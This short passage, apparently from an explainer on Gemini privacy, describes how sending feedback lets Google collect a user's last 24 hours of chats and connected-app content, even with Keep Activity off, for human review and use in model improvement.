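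If a user sends feedback about a problem, such as Gemini booking the wrong ride, Google can collect the last 24 hours of that user's chats along with the report, even if Keep Activity is off. This includes files and content from connected apps. Reviewers may read all of it, and Google may use it to improve its AI models.
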